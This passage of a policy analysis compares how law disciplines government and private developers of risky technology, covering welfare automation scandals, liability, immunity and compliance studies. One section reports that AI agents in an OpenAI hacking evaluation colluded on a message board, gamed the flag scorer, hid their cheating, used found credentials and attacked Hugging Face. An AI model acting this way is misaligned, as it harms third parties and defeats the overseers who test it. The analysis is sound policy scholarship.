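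The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after nearly two years, but a court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The settlement covers about 3,000 people, who will get back more than the agency wrongly claimed from them (Carr, 2024). It excludes many other victims because the agency first took money from them before a cut-off date (Michigan Public, 2022).

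The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the only one of these scandals that clearly involved machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications with a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect ones. Applications with high scores went to an official, who was not told the reason for the score. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

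Human decisions then caused much of the harm. If a parent had missed a small payment to the childcare provider or lacked a document, officials often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. A lawyer inside the authority warned in 2017 that it had wronged a group of parents and owed them compensation. Journalists brought the affair to wider attention from 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. An impact assessment should have identified the use of nationality as a problem, but it could easily have missed the practice of reclaiming the whole allowance, since the authority thought the law required this and the highest administrative court agreed until 2019.

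| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 | 2013–2020 (risk model) |
| People affected | About 430,000 | More than 20,000 wrong findings by computer alone | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Repayment and compensation | About A$750 million repaid; settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | About $21 million refunded; $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |
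| Software | Simple arithmetic | Fixed rules | Learned risk score, followed by human decisions |
| Check most likely to catch the error | Legal review | Test on a few real cases | Bias review, for nationality only |

In all three countries, people had no other agency to turn to, and the state could take their money before they had a fair chance to object. But these cases are famous because they went so badly wrong, so we can't tell from them how often public systems fail or whether companies' systems fail less. They are also mostly evidence about automation in general, and a duty limited to "AI" might not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. Robodebt's method was simple enough to check with a calculator, yet the government defended it for years. Agencies that cannot control simple rules have good reason to be more careful with models that nobody can read line by line.

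### Treating suppliers as part of the state

Private contractors helped build MiDAS, and some of its victims sued both the contractors and the officials. Crawford and Schultz argue that courts should treat companies like these as "state actors", which would make them liable for violating people's constitutional rights.

They want to close a gap that appears when people sue only the agency. A court can order the agency to stop using a system, but can't order a supplier that is not part of the case to explain or repair it. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, and the assessor who entered her answers could not help. In Houston, teachers challenged software that rated their performance. The supplier, SAS, let a single expert examine it, at the company's office and on a company laptop, with only pen and paper for notes.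 Nobody at the school district could explain the scores.

US courts may treat a private body as a state actor if it does a job that traditionally and exclusively belongs to the state, if the state compels its conduct, or if the two act jointly. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor under contract to treat prisoners was a state actor. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), it held that nursing homes were not state actors when they moved or discharged patients, because doctors made those decisions, even though the state had designed the forms they used. Crawford and Schultz think a supplier resembles the prison doctor when its software provides the "core logic" of a government decision, whereas a company that sells the agency a word processor does not.

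In 2018 a federal judge let constitutional claims over MiDAS proceed against SAS and another contractor, CSG. According to the plaintiffs, SAS had implemented and maintained the fraud-detection software and CSG had managed much of the project. The same ruling dismissed every claim against the two companies under Michigan's ordinary liability law, leaving only the constitutional claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. CSG was still a defendant when the due process claim later reached summary judgment, where the court considers the evidence (Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*).

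The proposal suits custom-built systems better than general-purpose models. If a benefits office writes its own instructions for an off-the-shelf chatbot, the developer has made few of the choices that decide a claim. The case against the developer would be stronger if its engineers had configured and tested the chatbot for that office. Crawford and Schultz accept that the doctrine may not reach criminal risk scores, because a judge can ignore them. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. It would give suppliers a reason to test their systems, but would not set rules for what to publish or when to report a failure.

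### Companies also have power over people

Banks can use AI to refuse someone a mortgage, employers to reject a job application, and social media platforms to silence a user. Losing a job may be worse than losing a small public benefit. People also may not have a real choice between companies. If most large employers in a town buy the same screening software, an applicant wrongly rejected by one may be rejected by the others. And Americans can't choose whether the main credit bureaus keep files on them.

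This objection shows that public ownership is only a rough proxy for power. Lawmakers have partly accepted this point by giving companies similar duties where their decisions matter a great deal. US law makes lenders tell people when a credit report has counted against them, and lets people dispute errors in it. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms give reasons for removing content. Each year, platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights, elections and other matters. The AI Act requires some banks and insurers to complete the same fundamental rights assessment as public bodies.

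Governments can still enforce some decisions more directly than companies can. Michigan could seize tax refunds based on its own fraud findings, while a private lender usually has to win in court before it can take a borrower's wages. The argument from state power therefore justifies stricter duties for coercive decisions, but not for everything a public body does, such as running NOAA's weather models, which don't take anything away from anyone.

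### Courts, auditors and voters

Agencies already face judicial review, public auditors and elections, so special AI duties might duplicate existing controls. These controls helped to produce repayments in the three welfare cases, but slowly. Australian tribunal members started ruling against Robodebt debts in 2017, but the department didn't appeal the rulings, so no higher court reviewed them. The rulings were also unpublished and settled only the individual cases, so the scheme continued for more than two years.

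Elections did little to protect claimants, who are a minority, and promising to be tough on benefit fraud can win votes. Courts and auditors mostly examine decisions that an agency has already made. An assessment before launch fills that gap, and it can also make these older controls work better. If the Australian lawyers' warning had been public in 2015, the first person to receive a false debt could have used it to challenge the debt in court.

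### The cost of waiting

Public agencies generally adopt new technology more slowly than companies, and heavy procedure could widen the gap. Claimants wait longer for their money when approval of a useful benefits tool is delayed. Officials without advanced AI may also struggle to supervise companies that have it, or to respond quickly enough to a cyberattack that AI has made more dangerous. An agency that has put off using AI for years may also have to buy it in a hurry during a crisis, when its staff are most likely to drop burdensome safeguards and it has little power to bargain with suppliers.

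In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues give this objection some support. They argue that US agencies were denied legal flexibility and technical resources for decades, and that the resulting crisis now drives hasty attempts at technological fixes. Understaffed state agencies are experimenting with AI to run benefits programs, and one agency claimed that its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. But that example is also a good reason for testing, since a system that teaches itself the rules may get some of them wrong.

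Legislators can reduce the delay by scaling the checks to the potential harm. A system that accuses people of fraud or cuts their income should need strong evidence before it starts. One that only speeds up clear approvals, and leaves every refusal to a human, could start after a much lighter check. Agencies could also reuse each other's assessments when they buy the same product for the same purpose. Legislators have to weigh the time these checks take against the damage a failure can do. MiDAS cost $47 million, and the refunds and settlement came to about $41 million, not counting the harm to people who had lost wages or tax refunds.

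### Does the argument reach a laboratory?

Suppose a national laboratory trains a powerful chemistry model that no agency has used yet. The laboratory hasn't taken away anyone's benefits or liberty, so coercion gives little reason to regulate the training. An exception is a laboratory that trains a model on tax or medical records that people had to hand over. Another is a laboratory that builds a model for the police or a benefits agency, because decisions made during training, such as whether to include nationality, could cause unfair treatment later and might be hard to reverse.

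A broader reply relies on the state's duty to protect life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international human rights law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely this is. It applies the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty does not justify postponing action against a possible irreversible harm. Lawyers still dispute exactly what that principle requires, but if the paper is right, a state could hardly exempt its own laboratories from such regulation.

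That duty would also apply to dangerous private laboratories. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must protect life from dangerous activities, "whether public or not". By the same reasoning, a model that could help someone make a nerve agent needs equally good safeguards in a government laboratory and in a company. The state's power over people is a reason for stricter duties only when an agency plans to use the model on them.

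## Do markets and courts discipline companies in ways they do not discipline governments?

A dangerous model needs equally good safeguards whoever owns it, but the law may not need to put equal pressure on every owner. A careless company can lose customers, investors or insurance coverage, and it can be sued. A government agency has no shareholders, seldom buys insurance and is hard to sue. If the market already makes companies careful, legal duties might do more good when applied to government agencies.

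### Five kinds of pressure

Customers can take their business elsewhere, but this improves safety only if they can see the danger, have a safer supplier to switch to, and expect to suffer some of the harm themselves. A hospital whose AI transcription tool invents symptoms will probably notice and can buy a different one. But it can't easily find out whether the supplier's unreleased models escape from their test environments.

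Investors can refuse to fund a company, or pay less for its shares, if they expect an accident to reduce its profits. To do this, they need to hear about problems early. Harm to other people affects investors' returns only if the company eventually pays for it.

Insurers can charge careless clients more or turn them away. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often accidents happen and what they cost, usually from years of past claims. It also needs enough money to pay if many clients claim at once.

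A bad reputation makes it harder to win contracts and hire good engineers, but only if the bad news gets out.

Finally, courts can make a company pay damages to people it has harmed. In a negligence case, a US court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and following common practice isn't always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same logic, a developer that skipped a cheap safety test could lose in court even if all its competitors skipped it too. The victims would still have to prove that the developer caused the harm, and the developer would need enough money to pay them.

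### The case for relying on the market

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects reputation to matter a great deal to AI companies, because they want to sell large-scale automation to corporate customers, including heavily regulated ones. A respected safety certificate might therefore influence them more than the threat of an ordinary fine. He proposes that the government license several competing private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join would be protected from most lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

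Developers might all pick the most lenient auditor. The government could discourage this by revoking a negligent auditor's licence, and every company that auditor had certified would then lose its legal protection.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would do worse. Agencies are slow to adopt technology, Congress often underfunds them, and professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, would lobby for rules that protect their jobs. He also doubts that lawsuits are a good way to police misuse. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and only about half of the money awarded in US injury cases reaches the victims. Ball still wants safety requirements beyond market pressure. Developers certified under his proposal would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires, and reckless ones would lose their protection.

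In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) applies an argument from the economist Harold Demsetz to AI regulation. In 1969 Demsetz criticised the "Nirvana" approach to policy, in which people compare a real market with an ideal alternative and conclude that the market has failed. Zhang says many proposals make this mistake because they show that companies want profit, but not that a government with less expertise and slower reactions would control the risks better.

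He also claims that companies under enough market pressure will voluntarily keep making their systems safer, but he offers no measurements to support this. He says self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement and the public wants it. Those conditions fit a chatbot's wrong answers much better than the security of a model's weights. Demsetz's warning also applies to anyone who compares real government laboratories with companies in an ideal market.

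### When the harm is larger than the company

Market pressure is weakest against catastrophic risks. The people who die in an engineered epidemic may never have been customers of the company whose model helped cause it, so they could not have taken their business elsewhere. Competition can also make things worse. Kierans and colleagues warn that it encourages companies to put speed ahead of safety. A developer that spends three more months on testing loses three months of sales to its rivals, and the accident it is trying to prevent might never have happened anyway.

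Another problem with damages is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $20 billion wants to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost other people $500 billion. The expected harm is 0.1 × $500 billion, or $50 billion. Shareholders aren't liable for the company's debts, so the most they can lose is the company itself. Their expected loss is 0.1 × $20 billion, or $2 billion, which is 4% of the expected harm.

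The company could buy one of two safeguards. The first would halve the 10% chance of a disaster. The second would leave that chance unchanged but limit the damage to $100 billion, perhaps by making the model easier to shut down.

| | No safeguard | Halve the chance | Limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of disaster to others | $500 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
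| Expected harm | $50 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| Owners' expected loss | $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Value of safeguard to the public | | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Value of safeguard to the owners | | $1 billion | Nothing |

If the first safeguard cost $3 billion, it would be well worth the money for society but not for the owners. The second is even better for the public, but the owners have no financial reason to pay for it, because they lose the whole company either way. These figures also assume that victims always win in court. If they won only half the time, the owners would bear 2% of the expected harm instead of 4%.

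Real managers also care about their careers and other people's lives, so they may be more careful than this suggests. A richer company also has more to lose. One worth $1 trillion could in theory pay for a $500 billion disaster, but most of its value would come from expected future profits, which could vanish just when the victims needed the money.

Nuclear power has a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a US accident at the maximum insurance available to it, according to Kierans and colleagues. Victims should get some money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage itself. A federal regulator also licenses and inspects reactors, so the United States does not rely on liability alone to keep them safe.

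### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well they can break into software. An agent passes by capturing a secret code, called a "flag", from a vulnerable program. Each agent worked in a separate sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. On 8 July, an agent that had found no legitimate way to solve its task set up a message board on an internal server. Within hours, more than 50 other agents were posting there, and they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. Many then looked for ways to stop the automatic scorer from detecting that they had cheated.

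One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It later designed a malicious upload that would make Hugging Face's server return unrelated files. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board between 7 and 13 July joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined to learn how the scorer worked.

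OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's customers could hardly have prevented this attack by switching suppliers. The model behind most of it was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's technical report. Customers also had no obviously safer supplier, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and attacked companies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

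In April 2025, Ball had described a similar case, in which a model escapes from its test environment and starts defrauding people. He thought few would dispute that the developer should be liable. The legal protection he proposed covers misuse by customers, so it would not have helped OpenAI here.

### What the break-in cost OpenAI

There is little sign that customers left. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that growth sped up after OpenAI launched a new model in June. By the end of September, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, 77% more than a year earlier, and sales to businesses had more than doubled. The Wall Street Journal reported that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI says revenue is growing rapidly. If growth did stall, the break-in is only one possible cause.

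Investors also kept funding OpenAI, reportedly putting in $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026), the company had hoped to list its shares at about $1.5 trillion but postponed the listing until 2027. To explain the delay, Blakeley points first to a weakening AI boom and a shortage of investors' money. AI shares fell sharply in October, but in response to a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Nobody appears to have measured a separate effect of the break-in. It did limited damage, so a small reaction may have been reasonable.

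Insurance is unlikely to impose much discipline on AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). Aon's head of cyber risk said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for the companies that build models, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money in a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive can pay claims, but it is unlikely to impose strict terms on its owner.

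Insurers generally responded to the summer's incidents in two ways. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI, and had too few past claims to price the risk well. Some were discussing exclusions for cases where a single model's failure affects many clients at once. More general liability insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). An exclusion gives policyholders a reason to be careful because they bear the whole loss, but it leaves the insurer no reason to check whether they are.

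Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Even the full amount would have been less than 0.01% of OpenAI's November valuation.

Most of the pressure since then has come from governments. On 16 November California sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It wants a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). At least eight states had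 already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these cases or inquiries has yet produced a final result.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two entities would owe a total of $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading message to the public as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation.

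The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If so, customers, investors and insurers could not have reacted to the others. A duty to disclose incidents would strengthen market discipline, so the market is unlikely to make that duty unnecessary.

### Suing a government

California has brought a consumer protection claim against OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but it could not have brought the same claim against its own state university. In *California Medical Association v. Regents of the University of California* (2000), a state appeal court held that the university was not a "person" under that law.

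The more general obstacle is sovereign immunity, the rule that people can't sue a government without its consent. The US government gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. If a federal employee negligently injures someone while doing their job, the victim can sue the United States, roughly as if it were a private employer. The victim can't get punitive damages or, in most cases, sue the employee personally. The act also doesn't allow strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

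The Federal Tort Claims Act's *discretionary-function exception* matters most for AI. A claim fails if it is based on a decision that required judgement about policy, such as how to balance safety against cost, even if the official judged badly. In 1947 fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded in Texas City, killing more than 500 people. The Supreme Court held in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the government was immune, because officials had used their discretion in deciding how to make, pack and label the fertiliser. Congress later passed a special act to compensate the victims.

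The exception does not protect an official who breaks a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the agency had no discretion to ignore that requirement.

The absence of safety duties can also protect a federal AI developer from lawsuits. If no rule requires an agency to test whether a chemistry model helps users make nerve agents, its decision not to test is probably discretionary and therefore shielded from suit. If a rule did require the test, victims could sue over the agency's failure to run it. A company doesn't get this protection when lawmakers leave it unregulated.

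State governments have their own immunity and often limit what they will pay. Texas accepts liability only for certain kinds of accident, and caps payments for injuries at $250,000 per person and $500,000 per incident. If a model from a Texas state university injured 10,000 people in one incident, they would share at most $500,000, or $50 each.

### Contractors and federal laboratories

The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover harm done by contractors, so someone injured by a mistake at Argonne would normally sue UChicago Argonne LLC, the company that runs the laboratory. But the Energy Department's contracts generally require the department to reimburse laboratory contractors for damages that insurance doesn't cover, with exceptions that include wilful misconduct by the contractor's managers. Taxpayers may therefore pay for a careless mistake, so a lawsuit may discipline the contractor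 less than it would an ordinary private company.

A supplier may also have the *government contractor defence*. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned because the escape hatch of his helicopter opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
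- the equipment met them;
- the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A company that sold the Pentagon an ordinary chatbot would struggle to meet the first condition, because the government did not design the chatbot or approve its details. A company that trained a targeting model to the Pentagon's own specifications would have a better case. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose what they know. Courts disagree about how far the defence extends beyond military equipment.

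In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court confirmed that a state cannot directly regulate a federal facility doing federal work, even one run by a contractor, without clear permission from Congress. The wording of New York's frontier AI law would therefore not be enough for the state to regulate Argonne's work for the government.

Congress can allow states to fine federal agencies. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal environmental laws did not let Ohio fine the department for past pollution at another uranium plant. Later that year, Congress changed the hazardous waste law to allow such fines. It could do the same in a law on frontier AI.

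New Mexico used this power after a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground store in February 2014. The drum burst because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The state proposed fines of about $54 million, and the Energy Department settled by agreeing to fund about $74 million of roads, water systems and other projects. The department also cut the laboratory contractor's annual fee from a possible $63 million to about $6 million, and later put the contract out to competition.

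### Fining a public body

The EU AI Act sets high maximum fines for companies but lets each member state decide to what extent to fine its own public authorities. Fines for EU institutions have separate, much lower limits.

| Breach | Companies | National public authorities | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Each country decides | €1.5 million |
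| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Each country decides | €750,000 |

For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies. The Act separately allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. There is no special rule for public bodies under this separate system, so a state university that supplied such a model in the EU could in principle face the maximum fine.

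EU data protection law also lets countries decide whether and how much to fine public bodies. Germany generally does not fine them, and Ireland limits such fines to €1 million. The Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality in the childcare benefits affair, but the money only moved from one part of the Dutch state to another.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has mostly reprimanded public bodies since 2022 and fined them only in the worst cases. It argued that a fine on a public body doesn't affect shareholders or directors as it would in a company, and takes money from services that the victims may use. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce, which put officers at serious risk of being targeted by paramilitaries. Without this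 policy, the fine would have been £5.6 million.

The regulator's argument is reasonable, but to some extent it also applies to companies, because most shareholders have done nothing wrong either. A fine can influence managers in both sectors if it takes money they wanted to spend on something else. Whether this happens in government depends on whose budget pays. When someone wins a negligence case against the US government, the money usually comes from a permanent Treasury fund, so the agency responsible may lose nothing. In 2002, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to repay the fund in discrimination and whistleblower cases.

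In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the law professor Daryl Levinson doubted that financial penalties reliably deter governments. He argued that governments respond to political costs and benefits, and that money matters to them only when it affects politics. On this view, a small fine that makes the front page could deter an agency more than a large one that nobody notices.

Making officials pay personally would be more direct, but their employers usually pay on their behalf. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), law professor Joanna Schwartz studied civil rights cases against the police in 44 large US jurisdictions and found that officers had paid 0.02% of the money awarded to victims.

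Court orders to stop an activity don't raise the question of who pays damages. Since 1976, US law has generally let people ask a federal court to stop unlawful agency action if they don't seek damages. They must show that the action has harmed them or is about to, which is difficult if a government laboratory is secretly training a dangerous model.

An inspector from outside the agency could act before anyone was harmed. Legislators could give the inspector access to classified work and the power to halt a training run until the laboratory had finished its safety tests. At a contractor-run laboratory, the government could also link part of the contractor's annual fee to AI safety. NOAA and other agencies that build models with their own staff pay no such fee, so the inspector's power to halt work would matter more there.

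## Do governments follow safety rules as well as companies do?

If an inspector could halt a government laboratory's work, one public body would be giving orders to another. Political scientists have long doubted that this works well. Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, argued that a regulator can change a company's behaviour more easily than another government agency's. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, sets out the four reasons they gave.

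Government agencies can be harder to regulate than companies, partly because regulators have less financial leverage over them. Federal health officials can threaten to withhold Medicare payments from a private hospital, but Veterans Administration hospitals get their funds directly from Congress. Agencies also have competing goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had a poorer environmental record than most private utilities, but its mission was to supply cheap electricity to poor people, who might have had to pay for cleaner plants. A parent company can change a subsidiary's budget, staff or structure, but a regulator can't do this to another agency. Finally, each agency has its own political allies, and courts are reluctant to settle disputes between two parts of the same government.

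Those allies can help an agency escape a legal restriction, as the TVA's Tellico Dam shows. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished dam because it threatened the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The following year Congress exempted the dam from the law, and the TVA completed it. Wilson and Rachal concluded that people who want more regulation might do better to leave daily operations in private hands.

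Koppell was not convinced. He argued that cutting off a hospital's Medicare money would hurt its patients, which makes the threat less useful than it looks, and that regulators of private companies also have to balance competing goals. His main objection was that Wilson and Rachal had given examples only of public bodies. Without private ones for comparison, their examples might show only that regulation is difficult. He compared a few published case studies from both sectors and found no dramatic differences, although the public cases seemed to differ in culture and in how much judges were involved.

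### Power plants, hospitals and water

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They start from a simple model in which a manager obeys a rule if

cost of complying + cost of raising the money < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + other losses.

Two equally honest managers could respond differently to the same law, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a water utility needs $200,000 of new testing equipment, and the penalty for going without it is $500,000. A private utility can raise the money for $20,000 in paperwork, so complying costs $220,000. If it violates the law, it has a 40% chance of being penalised and loses another $50,000 through damage to its reputation, for an expected cost of $250,000, so it buys the equipment. A city utility has to persuade the council to raise water bills,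 which its manager would pay $100,000 to avoid, so complying costs the equivalent of $300,000. If its chance of a penalty is 30% and its other losses are $10,000, violating has an expected cost of only $160,000, so it goes without the equipment.

A regulator may also hesitate to fine a city, because the fine takes money from the public that the regulator serves and the city may have allies in the legislature who can get it reversed. Konisky and Teodoro therefore predicted that public bodies would break rules more often and that regulators would punish them less.

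They tested this on two US environmental laws that apply to both sectors. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. About 89% of these were public. They controlled for differences between states and years, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and features such as a utility's water source.

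| Outcome | Estimated difference at public facilities | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean air rules during a year | About 1 percentage point more likely | 9% higher |
| Power plant or hospital is a "high-priority violator", usually of pollution limits | About 1 percentage point more likely | 20% higher |
| Water utility's health violations per year | 0.02 more | 14% higher |
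| Water utility's monitoring violations per year | 0.18 more | 29% higher |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the absolute gaps are small. Most facilities in both sectors followed the rules in a typical year.

The monitoring rules for water utilities are the closest to what AI laws require, since AI developers' duties to assess, publish and report are also mostly about producing information. A utility breaks these rules when it takes too few samples, analyses them badly, or fails to tell the public about its water on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations a better test of management than health violations, which a polluted river can cause. The gap between public and private utilities is largest for monitoring violations, which is a bad sign for laws that rely on agencies to document their own AI.

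The evidence on punishment is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the clean air rules were about 20% less likely to be fined, but only about 1% less likely to receive any punitive measure, and the latter difference was not significant. Public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement, which was also not significant. Konisky and Teodoro treat the water result as support for their argument because their data cover nearly every large utility, but chance could still explain a difference of that size.

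There are other reasons for caution. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports to the federal government under the Clean Air Act, public ownership no longer had a significant effect on violations, perhaps because the facilities were so varied. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) had earlier concluded that ownership made little difference in drinking water, although Konisky and Teodoro say the detailed results of that study broadly agree with theirs. Public hospitals may also take on harder work as providers of last resort, and local poverty figures account for this only roughly. Most of the public bodies were local. The federal government owned 15 of the 346 public power plants and 73 of the 3,797 public water utilities, so the study provides little evidence about how a national laboratory would behave.

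Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). The paper suggests several remedies, including money to help agencies comply, tougher enforcement and privatisation. The results don't show that agencies need stricter rules than companies, since a manager who can't afford to meet the present standard is unlikely to meet a higher one.

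### Nuclear plants under new owners

If public bodies comply less because they don't suffer the consequences of failure, a stronger profit motive might improve safety. Many people feared it would make safety worse when US states deregulated their electricity markets from the late 1990s and about half the country's nuclear reactors changed hands. The new owners sold power at market prices, so they had an obvious reason to skimp on maintenance.

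*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared safety at these reactors before and after the sale with the trend at reactors that kept their old owners. Hausman reports that safety improved after the sales, with falls in fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity, and Hausman puts the increase at more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because outages became shorter.

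She thinks the two improvements have the same cause. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner that sells at market prices loses a lot of profit every day the reactor is idle, and a safety problem can cause a long shutdown. The old owners could generally recover their costs through regulated prices, so they had less reason to worry about idle days.

The safety result has not held up well. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*. Based on both papers, the sales probably didn't make the plants less safe, but it is unclear how much safer they became.

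Hausman's study compares private owners under two pricing systems, not governments with companies, so it can't contradict Konisky and Teodoro. Its abstract describes the sellers as "public utilities", which in the United States often means private companies that provide a public service. Karney (2019), in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, makes clear that the sellers were investor-owned.

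It does show when a profit motive might help. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, because otherwise the owner might not lose any sales over a safety problem. Even then, an owner with limited liability has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and her data can't measure that risk directly. The frontier laws in California and New York don't give any AI regulator a comparable power to shut down a model.

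### The government's own nuclear sites

The US government has tried several ways of overseeing its own dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons from 1947, and in 1954 Congress also made it responsible for promoting civilian nuclear power and ensuring its safety. Critics thought the commission could not do both of these new jobs properly.

Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. One agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission became the safety regulator (Rothwell, 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete?*). Private reactor operators now had a regulator that did not also promote their industry. Rapid change in the industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the regulator's staff, and licensing slowed after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at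 Three Mile Island in 1979. The regulator also had authority over a government-owned power plant, since Browns Ferry belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority.

The reform left out most of the weapons sites. The department that made the weapons continued to regulate its own laboratories and factories, usually by supervising the contractors that ran them. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) counted more than 200 "high-hazard" nuclear facilities whose safety the department was still responsible for regulating, and called for stronger independent oversight.

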